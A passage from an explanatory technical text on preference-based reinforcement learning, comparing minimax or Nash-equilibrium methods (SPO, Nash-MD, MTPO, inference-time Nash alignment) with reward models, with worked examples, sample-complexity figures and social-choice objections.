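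The practical version of SPO keeps a queue of 10 to 100 recent trajectories and rewards each new trajectory by its win rate against them. It divides this reward equally among the steps and passes it to a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a learned Markov reward model that they kept updating during training. A program supplied all the preferences in these experiments.

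The first experiment combined three groups of raters, each with transitive preferences over three options, so that the overall preferences formed a cycle. SPO came very close to the minimax winner for a range of group sizes. The policy trained with the reward model typically settled on a single option.

The next test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. A trajectory lost to any trajectory that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it. Within a slice, ending farther from the center was better. By symmetry, a minimax winner should spread its endpoints evenly over all directions. The robot's endpoint moved around a circle of radius 10 during training, so its behavior averaged over training matched this prediction. But a policy that always ended at one point on that circle would lose to one that aimed for the slice ahead.

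When the preferences came from ordinary rewards, SPO learned at least as efficiently as the reward model in most tasks. When the program randomly reversed some labels, SPO did about as well in some environments and noticeably worse in others, perhaps because a reward model averages out some of the noise.

In the last test, the agent had a history-dependent goal, which was to maximize its total reward while earning no more than a fixed amount in the last quarter of the episode. An agent that earns reward at a steady rate can collect at most four times this cap. SPO consistently exceeded that total, while the reward model often struggled to reach it. This goal has a trajectory utility, so it tests history dependence rather than preference cycles. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to reward models in general, because a Markov reward can't represent the cap but a reward model with memory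 could.

### Why the theorem does not cover memoryless policies

The agents in these experiments chose actions from the current state alone, whereas the bound for SPO applies to policies that can respond to the whole history. The difference matters because a mixture of memoryless policies need not be memoryless. For example, no memoryless policy can reproduce an even mixture of the plans $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$. If it played $a$ with probability $p$ at step 1 and $q$ at step 2, it would need $pq = 1/2$ and $(1-p)(1-q) = 1/2$. These equations imply $p + q = 1$, but then $pq$ is at most $1/4$. Averaging the action probabilities of the two plans gives a coin flip at each step, which produces $(a,b)$ or $(b,a)$ half the time.

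Swamy and colleagues argue that a single policy can replace any mixture if the set of policies is convex. This is true for history-dependent policies but not for memoryless ones, which can do much worse than the mixture. Suppose that, among two-step action sequences, $aa$ always beats $bb$, $bb$ always beats $ab$, $ab$ always beats $aa$, and all three always beat $ba$. The minimax winner plays each of the first three a third of the time. An agent with memory can do this by playing $a$ first with probability 2/3, then flipping a coin to choose the second action after $a$ and repeating $b$ after $b$. The best memoryless policy, even if it knows the step number, plays $a$ with probability 0.62 at step 1 and 0.45 at step 2. Counting a tie as half a win, both $ab$ and $bb$ beat it about 62% of the time.

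### Learning from preferences with standard algorithms

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences mostly doesn't require new algorithms if an underlying reward exists. In their method, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm requests rewards from an interface that keeps the set of reward functions consistent with the comparisons so far. If these functions nearly agree on the requested reward, the interface returns that value. Otherwise, it has people compare the new item with a fixed reference item several times, converts the win rate into a reward difference, and removes the functions that don't fit.

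This takes as many episodes as the same algorithm would need with observed rewards. For a finite MDP where people compare single steps, the method needs on the order of $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes and

$$\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons, up to logarithms. Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the link function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference. If single-step rewards differ by at most 1, the logistic link function of the Bradley-Terry model has $\alpha \approx 0.2$. With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 1$, this formula then gives about 17 million comparisons.

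When people compare whole trajectories whose total rewards can differ by 20, $\alpha$ falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, and the factor $1/\alpha^2$ exceeds $10^{17}$. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a more careful analysis could replace the smallest slope with a local one.

The interface must know the link function. Suppose people prefer outcome $s_1$ to $s_2$ 70% of the time, $s_2$ to $s_3$ 80% of the time, and $s_1$ to $s_3$ 90.3% of the time. The logistic function fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different link function fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the agent choose between $s_2$ for certain and a gamble that gives $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and $s_3$ otherwise. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the logistic function and +0.005 under the other, so the best choice depends on which is correct. (The paper prints the gamble's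 two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make $s_2$ the better choice in both cases.)

More comparisons between these outcomes can't settle the question. A judge who never makes mistakes is even less informative, because if we only know that $s_1$ always beats $s_2$ and $s_2$ always beats $s_3$, we can't infer how $s_2$ compares with a coin flip between $s_1$ and $s_3$.

If no underlying reward exists, Wang and colleagues look for a minimax winner, which they call the von Neumann winner. They create two copies of the environment, with one player in each. Each player sees only its own history, and the reward is the probability that a judge prefers the first player's trajectory to the second's. Either player's equilibrium strategy is a minimax winner for the original task.

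If the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, both players can use existing algorithms for MDPs whose rewards change from episode to episode. This takes about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, up to constants and logarithms. With the sizes above and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 320 million episodes. At this $\varepsilon$, no policy beats the resulting policy more than 55% of the time.

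For judgments that depend on the whole trajectory, an adapted algorithm keeps every transition model and preference function that explains the data well. The amount of data it needs depends on the complexity of the classes of transition models and preference functions, including how often a new comparison can reveal an error that earlier ones did not. For the combination lock, this amount is still exponential in the number of steps.

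Wang and colleagues left open whether a single-player method could find the minimax winner. SPO is such a method in the sense that it trains only one policy, but that policy's rewards change whenever the policy does.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. They train a preference model to predict the probability that a person prefers one answer to a prompt over another. They then look for a policy that forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the preference model doesn't depend on how often each answer appears in the training data, but a Bradley-Terry reward does if the preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

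They also penalize each player for moving away from a reference policy $\mu$, usually the model before this stage of training. If $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, the first player's payoff is

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu),$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. A game without a penalty can have many minimax winners, but this one has exactly one equilibrium, and at equilibrium each answer's probability is proportional to $\mu(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}$.

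The penalty also changes which policy wins. For the cycle at the start of this section and a reference policy that plays all three options equally, solving this equation gives:

| Penalty $\tau$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 0.01 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| 0.1 | 19.6% | 36.6% | 43.7% |
| 1 | 32.0% | 32.4% | 35.6% |

A small penalty barely changes the minimax winner, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the policy chooses $z$, the Borda winner, most often. As the penalty grows, the policy moves toward the reference policy, and its remaining small differences from the reference depend on how often each option beats it.

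A rival can therefore beat the penalized equilibrium $\pi^*$ more than half the time. The equilibrium condition limits its win rate to

$$\tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,\mu)\big].$$

Suppose a rival always gives an answer that the reference model produces one time in a million. With $\tau = 0.01$, the rival's win rate could be as high as 64%. If the preference model is unreliable on such unusual answers, the developer may prefer a policy that avoids them.

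Munos and colleagues compute the equilibrium with an algorithm called Nash-MD. In each round, it forms an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy, then increases the probability of answers that beat this opponent. After $T$ rounds, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy is at most

$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

For a divergence of 0.01, this takes about 80,000 rounds at $\tau = 0.1$ and 8 million at $\tau = 0.01$. The bound applies to the last policy rather than an average of all of them, which is useful because storing many versions of a large language model takes a lot of space. However, the theorem assumes a table of answers and a known preference model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Ye and colleagues (2024) also analyze learning the preference model, from both new data and a fixed log, when it belongs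 to a finite class.

In a text summarization experiment judged by another language model, the best version of Nash-MD won 60% of its comparisons with a policy trained with a reward model and 59% of those with plain self-play. A policy trained only to beat the reference model won 15% of its comparisons with the reward-trained policy. Munos and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair contest between preference models and reward models, because the two learned models may differ in quality. The result therefore doesn't show that handling cycles caused the improvement.

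### Conversations, images and sampled answers

A judge may compare only finished dialogues. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) treats the dialogue so far as the state and values each possible reply by the expected preference for the finished dialogue over one produced by the current policy, minus penalties for deviating from the reference policy. The paper's main algorithm, MTPO, plays against the current policy, so it doesn't need the separate mixed opponent that Nash-MD uses.

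Munos and colleagues note that the last policy from MTPO converges to the penalized equilibrium, but at a speed that depends on the smallest nonzero probability in the reference policy. This is a serious limitation for language models, which give some replies extremely small probabilities. The bound for Nash-MD doesn't depend on this probability.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts self-play to image generators that turn noise into an image over many steps. It assumes that only the final image matters, so comparing two images also counts as comparing the sequences that produced them. An extra penalty for moving too far from the previous policy makes training more stable.

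A developer can also find an equilibrium without retraining the language model. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws $N$ answers to a prompt from the reference model, compares them in pairs, and computes an equilibrium over those answers. Solving the game exactly takes time roughly proportional to $N^{3.5}$, so the paper also gives a self-play method with simple updates, Nash Mirror Descent. Both methods need on the order of $N^2$ comparisons (100 answers form 4,950 pairs).

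The two methods have the same error bound, proportional to an error term for the prompt times a coverage coefficient. More rounds of self-play therefore can't make up for a poor preference model or for good answers that the reference model rarely produces. But both methods choose between complete answers, so they avoid the problem that memoryless policies have with mixtures.

### Randomizing over disliked options

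In the example, the minimax winner returns $x$ or $y$ two thirds of the time, and each of these wins only 45% of its comparisons on average. It returns $x$ one time in six, although 80% of raters prefer $z$ to $x$. A user may reasonably ask why the system is designed to give such an answer.

Swamy and colleagues reply that no choice can please everyone, and that randomizing avoids making a large part of the population consistently unhappy. If the system always played $z$, the 60% of raters who prefer $y$ would be disappointed every time. This argument is good when a chatbot answers similar questions many times, but weaker for a single irreversible decision, because there are no later draws to compensate the people who dislike the outcome.

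Randomizing is also unnecessary when there is a good compromise. If a fourth option beats each of $x$, $y$ and $z$ more than half the time, it is a Condorcet winner, and the minimax winner always plays it.

However, a Condorcet winner can be an option that many people hate. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B, but answer A seriously harms the other 49%. Answer A wins the comparison because a pairwise vote doesn't record how strongly people feel. A reward model fitted to the same votes would also rank answer A first.

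### Sensitivity to the alternatives

If the only options are $x$ and $y$, the minimax winner assigns probability 1 to $x$. Adding $z$ reduces that probability to one sixth, even though the preference between $x$ and $y$ is unchanged. The result can therefore depend on which alternatives the developer includes.

Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 theorem by Brandl, Brandt and Seedig that offers a partial defense. It states that the minimax winner is the only solution that satisfies two consistency conditions. Under population consistency, if two groups have the same winner, merging the groups doesn't change it. Composition consistency concerns sets of similar options, and implies that adding copies of one option doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

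A reward model lacks this protection against copies. If we add two copies of $y$ to the example, the average win rate of $x$ rises to 57.5%, because it beats all three versions of $y$, and $z$'s falls to 50%. If every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model now ranks $x$ first instead of $z$. The minimax winner still gives $x$ a probability of one sixth and $z$ one third, and the versions of $y$ share the remaining half. This matters for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

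A new option can displace the minimax winner only if it beats the current mixture more than half the time, because otherwise the old mixture still meets the definition. The objection therefore applies only to new options this strong, and it is less clear that a good rule should be unaffected by them.

### Failure to match the population's preferences

If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another, the minimax winner always gives the first. A developer who wants the system to reflect the range of opinion might prefer it to give the two answers 51% and 49% of the time.

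Munos and colleagues argue that an equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than a reward model does. In their example, the combined preferences of three types of people form a cycle among three answers. Suppose 30.3% of the population favors $y_2$, 34.8% favors $y_1$ and 34.8% favors $y_3$. A policy that maximizes a fitted reward always gives $y_1$, and a small change in the population can make it switch entirely to $y_2$. The equilibrium gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ 34.8% of the time each and $y_3$ 30.3% of the time, and it changes smoothly with the population.

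But these probabilities don't match the group sizes either. The smallest group's answer, $y_2$, appears 34.8% of the time, while a larger group's answer, $y_3$, appears 30.3% of the time. The smooth change also depends on the preferences forming a cycle. With only two answers, the minimax winner switches completely when the majority changes, just as the reward maximizer does.

A penalty makes this switch more gradual. With an even reference policy and $\tau = 0.1$, a 51% majority gets its answer 52.5% of the time, and a 60% majority gets it 73% of the time. Matching a 60% majority would require $\tau \approx 0.25$, but matching a 90% majority would require $\tau \approx 0.18$, so no single penalty matches the majority's share on every question.

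*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) extends the game to more than two players and claims that this captures diverse preferences better. It supports this claim with higher scores on benchmarks for following instructions, matching preferences and reasoning. Higher scores alone do not show that the policy represents different groups in proportion to their size.

With three or more answers, pairwise comparisons may not contain the information needed to match people's first choices. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers $x, y, z$ and the other half ranks them $z, y, x$. In a second population, half rank them $y, x, z$ and the other half rank them $z, x, y$. Every pairwise vote is tied in both populations, but $x$ is the first choice of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. An algorithm that uses only the pairwise percentages therefore cannot match first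 choices in both populations. A developer who wants to match first choices has to ask people for them, or record which comparisons came from the same person.
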